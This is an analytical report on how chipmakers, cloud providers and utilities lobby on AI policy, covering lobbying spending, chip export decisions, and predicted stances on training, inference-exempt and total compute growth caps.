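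Both companies also slowed down before there was any agreement. OpenAI paused some training in September, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. In the example, a developer that cuts alone loses money, so these actions are some evidence of genuine concern, though not strong evidence, because neither was obviously expensive. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay, though they had been volatile since the company went public.

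The delay wouldn't have cost Nvidia much either. If pretraining the next model would have used a tenth of Anthropic's quarterly compute bill of nearly $10 billion, a six-week delay frees compute worth about $460 million, or about 0.4% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue. Anthropic can also use the chips for something else in the meantime, and it will probably do the pretraining later.

OpenAI's pause had no visible effect on Nvidia's revenue, which was 103% higher in the quarter that included September than a year earlier. But customers order chips many months in advance, so a short pause would hardly have shown up in that quarter's revenue even if OpenAI had decided to buy fewer.

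Nvidia was therefore opposing proposals that would barely have reduced its sales, at least directly. Huang's objection doesn't make much sense if he was thinking only of the next few quarters, but he may have been thinking further ahead. Slower progress could weaken customers' demand for AI, and once governments can decide how fast AI advances, they might also limit chips. In September, Amodei had suggested limiting compute for research, and Huang could not have known that Amodei would prefer another method by November.

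### How much Huang's statements prove

Huang contradicted several of Nvidia's large customers on stage and on television by opposing the slowdown they supported, even though the proposals posed little immediate threat to his sales. His opposition refutes the prediction that a supplier in Nvidia's position would stay quiet and let others argue against the slowdown. Nvidia would presumably be at least as willing to speak out against a rule that clearly reduced its sales.

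His statements are much weaker evidence about chipmakers in general. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that chipmakers as a group would fight a slowdown to protect their sales. If they would, Huang was very likely to oppose this one, say with a probability of 90%. But he had so many other reasons that he might well have opposed it anyway, say with a probability of 60%. On those numbers, hearing him object should raise the estimate from 50% to only 60%:

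0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The 60% is a guess, but Huang's statements would settle the matter only if the true figure were much lower. At 20%, for example, the estimate would rise to about 82%.

Further interviews with Huang wouldn't help much, because each would mix the same motives. AMD's position would be more informative, since AMD also sells AI chips but doesn't have the same long-running argument with Amodei. The positions of Broadcom and TSMC would also be useful, because both companies help produce Google's chips and would have to weigh their sales against the views of an important customer that supports pacing.

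## How these firms influence policy, and how often they win

Chipmakers and utilities have a mixed record of influencing government policy, though two well-known economic theories suggest they should be unusually good at it. Even their victories are hard to interpret.

### A few large firms against a large public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will organise more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. Successful lobbying benefits everyone in the group, including those who contributed nothing, so each member is tempted to let the others pay. A member will pay for a whole campaign alone only if

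(its share of the group's gain) × (the group's total gain) × (increase in the chance of winning) > cost of the campaign

Suppose a limit on AI compute would cost chip designers $3 billion a year in profit and benefit America's roughly 130 million households by the same amount in total. Nvidia has about two thirds of the market, so it would lose about $2 billion a year. A $10 million campaign would be worth paying for if it raised the chance of stopping the limit by half a percentage point. Each household would gain only about $23 a year from the limit, which gives it little reason even to write a letter in support.

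Olson called a group "privileged" if one member gains enough from a shared benefit to provide it alone. Chip designers are such a group, because Nvidia gains enough to lobby without a coalition. AMD benefits from Nvidia's lobbying whether or not it contributes.

Large groups sometimes organise, often because one person or organisation pays most of the cost. Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, has long been one of the biggest donors to the state's politicians. In 2018, the investor Michael Bills helped found Clean Virginia, which funds candidates who refuse Dominion's money. Politicians can also take up a cause that most voters would never organise around, as Senators Banks and Warren did with chip exports.

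Olson's theory also explains little about fights between large companies. Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act's priority for American buyers, and both had as much reason to organise as Nvidia did.

### Regulation shaped by the regulated

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, often to hold back competitors, and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money. In one test, he examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler found higher limits in states with more farm trucks, and in states where rail journeys were longer and trucks therefore competed less with trains.

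Under Stigler's theory, suppliers might try to shape a compute limit instead of blocking it. The export rule of November 2026 somewhat fits this pattern, because American cloud providers can ship chips to Malaysia without a licence while their Malaysian competitors cannot. But the theory is a poor fit for export controls in general, because BIS has repeatedly overruled the chipmakers and national security officials have their own goals.

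Electric utilities fit the theory better. A state commission deals with the same few utilities year after year, while most of their customers have never heard of a rate case. Voters elect the commissioners in about ten states, and governors or legislatures choose them in the others. *Regulators Roundtable* (Straus 2026) describes a network, run by the Republican group GOPAC, that connects commissioners with industry donors, pays for travel and helps finance campaigns.

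In the worst recent case, FirstEnergy, which owns several utilities, admitted in 2021 that it had bribed the speaker of Ohio's House. Prosecutors said about $60 million went to a group he controlled, in exchange for a law that subsidised two nuclear plants. FirstEnergy also admitted paying $4.3 million to a man who was about to become the state's chief utility regulator. Bribery is very different from ordinary lobbying, but the sums give an idea of how much one state's decisions can be worth to a utility.

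At the national level, utilities work through trade associations such as the Edison Electric Institute. The Energy and Policy Institute's *Utility trade association tracker* (2026) lists which utilities fund and help lead these groups. In many states, utilities can ask their commission to let them charge customers for the part of their membership dues that doesn't fund lobbying. Critics think the associations define lobbying too narrowly, which would mean customers are paying for campaigns against their own interests. Colorado, Connecticut and Maine banned utilities from charging customers for these dues in 2023.

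Utilities' familiarity with their commissions can matter more than a company's size. For example, Ohio's commission sided with AEP in a dispute over data-centre contracts, although the four technology companies that opposed it are each many times larger.

### What the companies spend in Washington

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. The table combines figures from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) and digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. The amounts for Google and Microsoft are half of what they spent in the first six months of the year.

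| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | about $3.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $2.5 million |
| Oracle | $2 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Stan also gives a total of $21.25 million for the seven largest technology companies, which leaves roughly $8 million for Amazon, Apple and Tesla combined. Amazon alone has usually reported $4 million to $5 million a quarter in recent years.

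Together, utilities spend far more on lobbying than Nvidia. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, put their federal lobbying at more than $100 million a year in the early 2020s, spread across dozens of companies and associations. That is comparable to the $109 million for tech lobbying in the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026).

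Nvidia spends very little on lobbying for a company of its size. It reported $4.97 million for 2025, according to *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026). At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia earns that much operating profit in less than nine minutes. Oracle spends more than Nvidia despite having a much weaker market position, which seems to contradict Zingales's argument that dominant firms spend more on politics.

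Lobbying filings are a poor measure of influence. They cover everything a company lobbies about, so much of Meta's spending probably has nothing to do with compute. They also reflect little or none of the value of a chief executive's friendship with the president. Jensen Huang could phone Donald Trump or take his call on stage, and no amount of paid lobbying would clearly substitute for that access.

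But the spending is rising quickly. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. POGO must count differently from Stan, because its growth figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while the table adds up to $4.4 million. The trend is therefore more reliable than the amounts.

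The number of organisations that reported lobbying about data centres doubled in a year, according to *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026). *Data Center Energy Concerns Drive Federal Lobbying To Record Levels* (Prior, 2026) counts more than 200 that lobbied between April and June on proposals related to data centres' demand for electricity. These organisations don't all want the same thing, so more lobbying doesn't necessarily mean more pressure in one direction.

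### Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association

CBS News reported on 1 December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China (*Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*). Part of the effort went through the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), where Teter has long been a board member.

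Most of the $10.5 million was not the SIA's own money. *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), a summary of the CBS report, puts the SIA's 2025 lobbying spending at $1.8 million, its highest total ever. Nvidia's $4.97 million brings the total to about $6.8 million, and Pritchard could not find the other $3.7 million in the public filings. CBS may have had a good source for it, but the $10.5 million is better understood as an estimate for a wider campaign than as the SIA's budget.

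Nvidia's lobbying staff grew from 4 in 2022 to 34, according to Turner. CBS News' sources said Teter spoke several times a day with senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. One former SIA official accused Teter of co-opting the association to fight export controls. Former colleagues may hold grudges, but Olson's theory predicts something similar. The member with the most at stake does most of the work, and it probably also chooses the group's direction.

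Nvidia can afford to lobby alone, but working through a chip industry association makes its requests sound less self-interested. The association can also speak for companies with factories in many states, whereas Nvidia mostly pays others to make its chips.

Nvidia also used less conventional tactics, such as describing the GAIN AI Act in 2025 as the work of "AI doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. This surprised the bill's Republican supporters, who thought they were putting America first, and probably persuaded few of them.

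Teter also became a liability for the company. He oversees both lobbying and compliance, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026), so he was responsible for arguing against the export rules and for making sure Nvidia followed them. Lawmakers questioned him behind closed doors on 2 December. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had named Teter as the person ultimately responsible for compliance, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (2026).

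### Joint groups and election money

In 2024 the research institute EPRI started DCFlex, a project that brings together chip, cloud and energy companies, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Constellation and Duke Energy. It tests ways for data centres to use less power when the grid is under strain. The project does research rather than lobbying, but good results would help the industry argue that data centres can connect to the grid without causing blackouts.

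The AI Infrastructure Partnership is an investment group whose members include BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia, and it works with NextEra, which owns Florida's largest utility. In October 2025, it joined a $40 billion deal to buy Aligned Data Centers, so its members share a stake in new construction. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, which former Senator Kyrsten Sinema helps lead, lobbies more directly for building data centres and power plants.

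These firms are probably strong allies on construction but weak ones on nearly everything else. Cloud providers and utilities disagree about who should pay for power lines, and Nvidia and its largest customers disagreed about who should get chips first.

Compute suppliers have been late to spend on elections, while large utilities have had political action committees (PACs) for decades. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC* reports that Nvidia registered a PAC in late August 2026, about ten weeks before the midterm elections. Eligible employees can each give it up to $5,000 a year, and it can support candidates from both parties. Federal law lets a PAC like this give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, or $10,000 if the candidate runs in both a primary and a general election.

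Super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, matter much more. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025, mostly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports stricter rules. The best-known AI money in elections has come from developers and their investors, and Nvidia's committee is very small by comparison.

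### Wins and losses

The table lists ten decisions on chip exports, with what the government or Congress seemed to want beforehand.

| Date | Decision | Result for suppliers | Government's position beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips for China | Loss for Nvidia | Wanted controls |
| October 2023 | Tighter controls | Loss for Nvidia | Wanted controls |
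| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule issued | Loss for Nvidia and Oracle | Wanted controls |
| April 2025 | H20 sales to China halted | Loss for Nvidia | Unclear until the decision |
| May 2025 | Diffusion rule abandoned | Win for Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft | New administration, undecided |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Win for Nvidia, later at the price of 15% of revenue | Had halted the sales itself |
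| December 2025 | GAIN AI Act left out of the defence bill | Win for Nvidia, loss for Microsoft and Amazon | White House opposed the act |
| December 2025 | H200 sales to China allowed | Win for Nvidia, at the price of 25% of proceeds | Leaned towards allowing sales |
| November 2026 | New licences for Malaysia and four other countries | Loss for Nvidia, partial win for American clouds | Wanted controls |
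| December 2026 | Blackwell ban and location checks agreed for the defence bill | Probable loss for Nvidia | Both parties in Congress wanted controls |

Nvidia won four of the ten, all between May and December 2025, when the administration wanted to sell American chips around the world. It lost before and after that. The timing is more informative than the proportion, which doesn't mean much because someone else could reasonably split or merge these events.

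The H20 and H200 approvals brought Nvidia little money, and the payments attached to them were legally doubtful. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Constitution bans federal taxes on exports and that another law bars BIS from charging fees for export licences.

Most of Nvidia's losses came from the executive branch, which can write an export rule without a vote. Proposals are much easier to stop in Congress. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the side with more money did not reliably win. On most issues, policy did not change over four years. The GAIN AI Act fits this pattern, since Nvidia only had to keep the law as it was. A defeat on the defence bill of December 2026 would be much more unusual.

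### When the government already agrees

Nvidia's influence on a decision is the difference it made to the chance of getting what it wanted:

influence = (chance of winning with lobbying) − (chance of winning without it)

Suppose there was a 75% chance that Congress would drop the GAIN AI Act without lobbying from Nvidia, and that Nvidia's lobbying raised this to 90%. Nvidia's influence would be 15 percentage points. But observers would see only that Congress dropped the act, which would probably have happened anyway.

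The 75% is made up, but the White House clearly opposed the act for its own reasons. In September 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was already urging Senate Republicans to remove it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration thought the act would interfere with recent deals to sell chips to China and with its strategy of spreading American technology worldwide. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* calls the result a major win for Nvidia, but also reports that the White House lobbied against the act. Microsoft and Amazon, which were on the losing side, each typically spend more on lobbying than Nvidia.

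Nvidia may have had its influence earlier, by persuading the administration. Sacks warned that export limits would help Huawei, which Huang had been saying for months. If Sacks got the idea from Huang, Nvidia deserves much of the credit for what looks like the government's own view. It's also possible that both men already believed it, and a supplier whose arguments suit the president's existing goals looks more powerful than it is.

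The H20 reversal is better evidence, because the same administration changed its mind within three months and Huang had met Trump shortly before. However, the United States was also negotiating with China over rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and Lutnick linked the chip sales to those talks. The Congressional Research Service notes that former officials complained about trading security decisions for concessions. Nobody outside the White House can say how much of the reversal was due to Huang rather than rare earths.

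The halt on H20 sales shows that access to the president does not guarantee control over policy. In early April 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club where seats reportedly cost $1 million. NPR then reported that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 chip. Within days, the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip to China.

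These firms sometimes lose even with White House support. In 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Trump administration supported the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

### Security, voters and the next Congress

By late 2026, suppliers faced much stronger opposition than they had a year earlier. Concern about Chinese access to American chips has always been bipartisan. According to S&P Global, Republican congressman John Moolenaar objected in writing to the H20 sales in July 2025, even though a Republican president had approved them. In January 2026, Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 to approve an early version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, the bill to ban Blackwell sales to China.

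Olson's theory doesn't explain votes like that well. The benefit of keeping chips from China is spread over the whole country, while the cost falls on a few companies, so under his theory the companies should have an advantage. But members of Congress can gain a reputation for being tough on China with almost no harm to their own voters. Nvidia's scandal made that reputation more valuable and made it embarrassing to be seen helping the company.

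Public opinion on AI itself is also unfavourable to suppliers. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. According to a September 2026 Pew report cited by POGO, views of data centres had become more negative. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". This is an exaggeration, because Anthropic spends more on lobbying than Nvidia and has asked for stricter rules, but most of the money is probably on the industry's side.

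Survey opinions matter little to politicians unless people vote on them. Electricity bills have already decided some elections, and utilities have noticed. In the summer of 2026, their executives tried to reassure investors that they could meet new demand without passing the costs to existing customers (Lutz 2026, *2026 Q2 roundup*). There is much less evidence that voters have chosen a candidate because of frontier AI training.

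MLex's *Nvidia scandal sparks renewed push for AI chip export controls* reports that Democrats called for more oversight of chip exports within days of winning the midterms. The senior Democrats on the two committees that handle taxes have opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Once Democrats have a majority in January 2027, they will be able to issue subpoenas without Republican votes. Passing new limits is harder because Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers.

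The change matters less to utilities, whose profits depend mainly on state commissions. Southern Company, which owns Georgia Power, is considering a $100 billion spending plan. *Southern Co. eyes $100B spending plan* (Lutz, 2026) reports that, after the midterms, the company's executives played down the risk that political change would affect its growth. Chief executive Chris Womack said he felt "pretty confident about what we have in place".

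## The stance each group would probably take on a growth cap

Suppliers would use their influence against a growth cap only if they expected to lose from it. The argument that they would lose assumes higher prices wouldn't make up for lost sales, but some industries have profited from limits on what they could sell. After Japan agreed in 1981 to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year, Japanese carmakers charged more for each car and kept the extra money.

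### Who collects the scarcity rent

A scarcity rent goes to whoever controls the good a rule makes scarce. Japanese carmakers collected it because they held the right to fill the quota. If the American government had auctioned that right, the carmakers would have bid against each other, and most of the gain would have gone to the US Treasury.

The same reasoning applies to limits on compute.

| Limit | What becomes scarce | Who collects the rent |
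|---|---|---|
| Quota on chip sales, given to the sellers | New chips | Chip designers, and owners of chips already in use |
| Cap on installed compute | Permission to run chips | Owners of installed chips, or the government if it auctions permits |
| Ban on new data centres | Buildings with a power connection | Owners of existing data centres |
| Cap on training compute | Permission to train larger models | No supplier, though leading developers might gain |

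A chip designer would probably much prefer a quota on its sales to a cap on installed compute, even if both allowed the same number of chips into use. Under a cap on installed compute, Nvidia and AMD would compete to sell to the few buyers with permission to install more. Chip prices would probably fall, and cloud providers would keep the savings.

A cap on training doesn't make anything that suppliers sell scarce, so higher prices can't compensate them for it.

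A ban on new data centres should raise rents in existing ones. But most large owners are also trying to build more, and the industry has fought moratoria hard. It seems to value growth more than higher rents on what it already has.

The current memory shortage shows how a rent can go to one supplier at another's expense. *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit* (Morales, 2026) reports that Micron's gross margin recently reached 86.25%. Nvidia's was 74.8%, and the company expects 71% to 72% in the current quarter. 钛媒体's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*, a Chinese report on Nvidia's August earnings call, attributes the decline to memory prices. If Nvidia's prices stayed the same, a margin of 71.5% would mean that the cost of producing $100 worth of chips had risen 13%, from $25.20 to about $28.50.

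Nvidia is raising its own prices, but it still expects a margin of only 72% to 73% in its next fiscal year. A quota on chips would help Nvidia take back some of the rent that memory makers now collect. If the quota held Nvidia's sales below the number of chips that the memory supply allowed, memory would no longer be the bottleneck and its price would fall.

### The price rise that would make up for lost sales

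Suppose Nvidia sells 100 chips at $100 each. At a gross margin of 74.8%, each chip costs $25.20 to produce, so the 100 chips earn $7,480. If a quota cuts sales to 80 chips, each one has to earn $93.50 to bring in the same profit. The price therefore has to rise to $118.70, an increase of 18.7%. In general,

price rise needed = gross margin × (share of sales lost) ÷ (share of sales kept)

This assumes that Nvidia can avoid the cost of the 20 chips it doesn't sell. If it had to pay for their parts anyway, it would need a 25% price rise to keep its revenue the same. A cloud provider with racks already in place would need a rise of about 24%, because leaving a rack idle saves it very little.

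Buyers would probably accept an 18.7% price increase if chips were scarce enough. A 20% cut in supply would raise the price by at least that much if each 1% increase in price reduced demand for chips by no more than about 1.3%.

If buyers would pay the higher prices that a quota would bring, Nvidia could charge those prices today. It may be holding back because high prices encourage customers to buy from AMD or design their own chips. A quota that also covered those rival chips would reduce that risk, so it could have some value even to a company as dominant as Nvidia. Memory makers would gain more from a quota on their own sales, because they compete with each other and antitrust law stops them from agreeing to produce less.

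A serious cap on all compute would cut sales by far more than 20%. In the earlier illustration, letting the world's stock of AI compute grow by half in a year instead of tripling reduced chip purchases by 68%. Nvidia would need to raise its prices by about 160% to make up the lost profit. Any price increase would recover some of that profit, but Nvidia is very unlikely to recover all of it.

Cloud providers could maintain their profits more easily. The same cap would leave them with half as many racks at the end of the year as they would have without it, but they wouldn't have to buy the missing racks. If a $4.5 million rack lasts five years and rents for $6.6 million a year, rents would have to rise by about 83% to keep profits the same, ignoring interest. Rents rose by about 30% in a few months of 2026 without any cap, so an 83% rise is possible if a rule halved supply.

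Nvidia's past behaviour is weak evidence of whether it would welcome a quota. It objected to the diffusion rule on the grounds that limiting exports to most of the world would "threaten economic growth and U.S. leadership" (Fortune, January 2025). But the rule's country caps would have done little to raise world prices, so Nvidia wasn't turning down extra profit from scarcity.

### Predictions for three kinds of cap

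The predictions below are for three versions of a growth cap:

- A **training cap** covers only the compute used to train frontier models.
- An **inference-exempt cap** covers all AI compute except what serves outside customers. It therefore includes experiments, and training by smaller companies.
- A **total cap** covers all AI compute in use.

Each cap lets the compute it covers grow by 50% a year and takes effect in the United States within a year, while chips are still scarce. The percentages are rough judgements of how likely each stance is to be the most common in the group if the cap came to a committee vote in Congress.

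| Group | Training cap | Inference-exempt cap | Total cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Oppose (75%) | Oppose (80%) | Oppose (95%) |
| Foundries and memory makers | No public position (75%) | No public position (55%) | Oppose (85%) |
| Diversified clouds | Accept with conditions (65%) | Accept with conditions (50%) | Oppose (75%) |
| Indebted compute-rental firms | No public position (55%) | Oppose (60%) | Oppose (80%) |
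| Regulated utilities | No public position (90%) | No public position (85%) | Oppose mildly (60%) |
| Merchant generators | No public position (75%) | No public position (65%) | Oppose (80%) |

Most of these groups would probably fight a total cap, while only chip designers seem likely to campaign against a training cap.

### Chip designers, foundries and memory makers

Nvidia has the clearest reason to fight a total cap. Besides losing sales, it might have to pay for parts it couldn't use. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, more than a year of revenue at the latest quarter's rate.

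Nvidia would probably oppose a training cap. A cap would cost the company little directly, but Jensen Huang opposed the 2026 calls to slow AI even though they hardly threatened its sales. This prediction is uncertain mainly because Huang no longer runs Nvidia. Colette Kress, the finance chief, is serving as interim chief executive (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). A permanent successor might be less interested in arguing with Anthropic, or might want to avoid another fight with Congress while the smuggling inquiry continues.

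A cap that exempts inference would affect more of Nvidia's customers and require someone to check what their chips were doing. That could be difficult, because a model writing training data for its successor does much the same computation as one answering a customer. Nvidia already worries that foreign customers won't accept software that reports where a chip is, and they would presumably like software that reports what the chip is doing even less.

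The prediction for chip designers would be wrong if Nvidia or AMD publicly supported a bill to limit training. It would also be doubtful if neither company's lobbying disclosures mentioned such a bill for two quarters after it was introduced.

TSMC and the memory makers would lose less than Nvidia from a training cap, since they also make parts for phones and ordinary servers. They have less to gain from speaking out, too. TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung are foreign companies that want American permits, tariff exemptions and subsidies, and they could expect Nvidia to make the argument for them.

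A total cap would badly hurt memory makers because it would end the shortage that makes them so profitable. At Micron's recent margin, memory that sells for $100 costs $13.75 to make. If the price halved, Micron's profit would fall by 58%, even if it sold the same amount of memory.

Micron expects the memory shortage to worsen through 2028, and customers have already committed to buying most of next year's supply (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). Under a growth cap, those commitments would protect Micron for a while if they fix the price. But memory factories take years to build, and the ones now under construction would open into a much smaller market.

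TSMC would probably object through trade bodies such as SEMI, which opposed the diffusion rule, while Micron, as an American company, could lobby for itself. If TSMC campaigned publicly against a training cap, the prediction that it would stay quiet would be wrong. If Micron or SEMI supported a total cap, that would show memory makers expect to gain from scarcity even when the rule restricts their customers.

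### Diversified clouds and compute-rental firms

Google and Microsoft are the suppliers most likely to accept a training cap, because their leaders supported pacing in September 2026. They would keep renting out the same racks, and a cap that applied equally to all developers would reduce their spending on training their own or their partners' models. Their conditions would probably include no limit on data centres and some assurance that Chinese developers wouldn't overtake them.

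These groups would more easily agree to a growth cap if politicians who dislike regulation also saw the appeal of using less compute for research. Leicht (2026) notes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might shift compute from research to inference, and that David Sacks has made a similar case for using compute on products instead of potentially uncontrollable AI self-improvement. Neither was asking for a law, though.

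Reactions to an inference-exempt cap are harder to predict. The large clouds run experiments in many fields and have thousands of corporate customers who train small models. The cap might require them to inspect those customers' work, which could violate promises of confidentiality. They might accept the cap if it exempted anyone using less than some large amount of compute.

The large clouds have a more complicated interest in a total cap than chipmakers do. Together with Meta, they own most of the world's AI chips, so they would collect much of the scarcity rent. A rule that let every owner expand by 50% a year would also protect them from smaller rivals that hoped to grow faster. They had a similar advantage under the diffusion rule, and Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) listed "Western Hyperscale Strength" among that rule's implications.

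Cloud providers would probably oppose a total cap even if it let them charge more for the chips they already own (scarcity rent), because they need chips for their own products as well as for renting out. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on building compute clusters this year. They wouldn't do that if they thought owning a fixed number of chips was the best strategy. If Microsoft or Amazon proposed dividing a total cap among existing owners, this prediction would be wrong, and scarcity rent would be the obvious explanation.

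Oracle and CoreWeave are in a more fragile position. A training cap wouldn't release customers from their contracts, but many of those contracts depend on frontier developers continuing to grow. ifeng's *硅谷AI大厂踩刹车，英伟达和白宫先慌了* (2026), a Chinese article on the calls to slow down, reports that Anthropic signed $517 billion of compute contracts in 11 months. That is about 13 years of its compute spending at the latest quarterly rate. A developer that commits to so much is counting on enormous revenue growth, and lenders would want to know how a cap would affect that growth.

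These firms also have a reason to say nothing in public, since admitting that a training cap threatened their customers could frighten their lenders. They may instead emphasise how many other customers they have. An executive of Lambda, another compute-rental firm, told The Information that demand comes from "way beyond the hyperscalers" and pointed to fast-growing AI start-ups. That may be true, but Lambda has an interest in investors believing it.

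An inference-exempt cap would affect more of a rental firm's customers, because smaller companies often rent chips to train their own models. A total cap might stop the firm from installing racks it had already borrowed money to buy. The firm would gain from higher rents on its existing racks, but a young firm has few racks compared with the number it has promised to build.

Oracle's share price would be a useful test. If it fell no further than Microsoft's on the day a training cap became likely, investors would presumably think Oracle's debts and dependence on OpenAI made little difference. If CoreWeave supported a total cap that covered its unfinished projects, the prediction for indebted firms would be wrong.

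### Utilities and merchant generators

The predictions for power companies are based only on how they earn money. A regulated utility would say little about a training cap or an inference-exempt cap, since neither would directly affect its return. This prediction is fairly safe because a utility that hadn't thought about the subject would also say little.

A total cap would reduce the number of new data centres and therefore the amount utilities could invest. Utilities would probably object through the Edison Electric Institute, and mention jobs and household bills more than their own profits. They might not object at all if voters in their states blamed data centres for expensive electricity. If several large utilities lobbied against a training cap, it would mean they expected the cap to reduce construction by much more than its direct effects would.

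Merchant generators would react to a total cap more strongly, since their income depends on demand forecasts. A training cap could also hurt their share prices, but they have more urgent fights over auction rules and subsidised competitors. They would probably oppose a training cap actively only if it led PJM, the grid operator, to lower its demand forecast. A merchant generator that welcomed a total cap would refute the prediction, unless it planned to sell its plants to a data-centre company anyway.

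### Shortages that already limit growth

Shortages already limit suppliers' growth, so a cap set above that limit would cost them nothing for now. In August, Nvidia forecast a full year's revenue in advance for the first time (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%*). That forecast, which is limited by supply, has since risen to about 75% growth.

If a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute as it did a year earlier, 75% more revenue means about 2.6 times as much compute sold. If other chipmakers grow at the same rate and the world's stock of AI compute tripled over the past year, the stock would grow by a factor of about 2.7 over the following year. A cap limiting annual growth in the total stock to a factor of 3 would have no effect, and a cap of 2.5 would have very little. The predictions assume a cap of 1.5, far below what suppliers can deliver.

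Growth might slow even further. Carnegie says grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are all becoming tighter constraints in the United States. If these constraints reduced growth to 50% a year without a federal cap, a total cap of 1.5 would cost suppliers little, and they would have less reason to oppose it.

But suppliers are spending heavily to end these shortages. Nvidia wouldn't have increased its supply commitments by more than $100 billion in a quarter if it expected to sell no more than it does now. A company that hopes to triple its output won't be satisfied with a cap just because its output is still below that level.

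A training cap could constrain developers even during a chip shortage, because a developer can increase its training compute faster than the world's total by using a larger share of it. Training runs have grown fivefold a year this way. The shortage makes such a cap easier on suppliers, because other customers are waiting for the chips.

### Whether inference would absorb the freed chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that the number of tokens (pieces of text) that AI models process has been growing about tenfold a year. The world's capacity to process them grows by only about 3.4 times a year.

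Suppose a developer uses half of its compute for research and a rule makes it switch all of that to serving customers, which is far more than a training cap would require. Its capacity to serve them would double. If demand had matched capacity before the rule and Epoch AI's trends continued, demand would catch up in about eight months.

A training cap could increase demand for inference. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that developers can compensate for a tenfold reduction in training compute with about 25 times as much inference. If training compute grew by a factor of 1.58 in a year instead of 5, it would end the year about 3.2 times smaller than without the cap. Matching the uncapped model's performance would then take about five times as much inference per task. MIRI also finds that extra inference stops helping after a point, so this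 wouldn't work for the hardest tasks.

But if a cap kept models smaller, each answer would take less compute, unless customers asked the model to think for longer. Lennart Heim told Scientific American, in *What is the AI compute crunch*, that larger models need more compute to run as well as to train.

Customers may also want less AI if it improves more slowly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models customers who care about both the quality of the AI and how much of it they can use. In the model, taking compute away from capability research makes them worse off because they have to wait longer for better AI.

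Epoch AI bases its demand estimates on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, and doesn't know how large the models processing them are. But a gap this wide leaves a lot of room for error, so inference would probably absorb the chips freed by a training cap for at least the first year or two. After that, it depends on whether demand can keep growing so quickly when models improve more slowly. Inference demand for the freed chips is the best reason to expect most suppliers to stay out of the fight over a training cap.

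### Fear that a first cap will lead to a stricter one

Even a supplier that expected to lose nothing from a training cap might oppose it as a precedent for a total cap. In the earlier illustration, a training cap reduced chip purchases by about 3% at most, while a total cap reduced them by 68%. If a training cap made a total cap five percentage points more likely, the expected loss from that added risk would be 3.4%, which is more than Nvidia would lose from the training cap itself.

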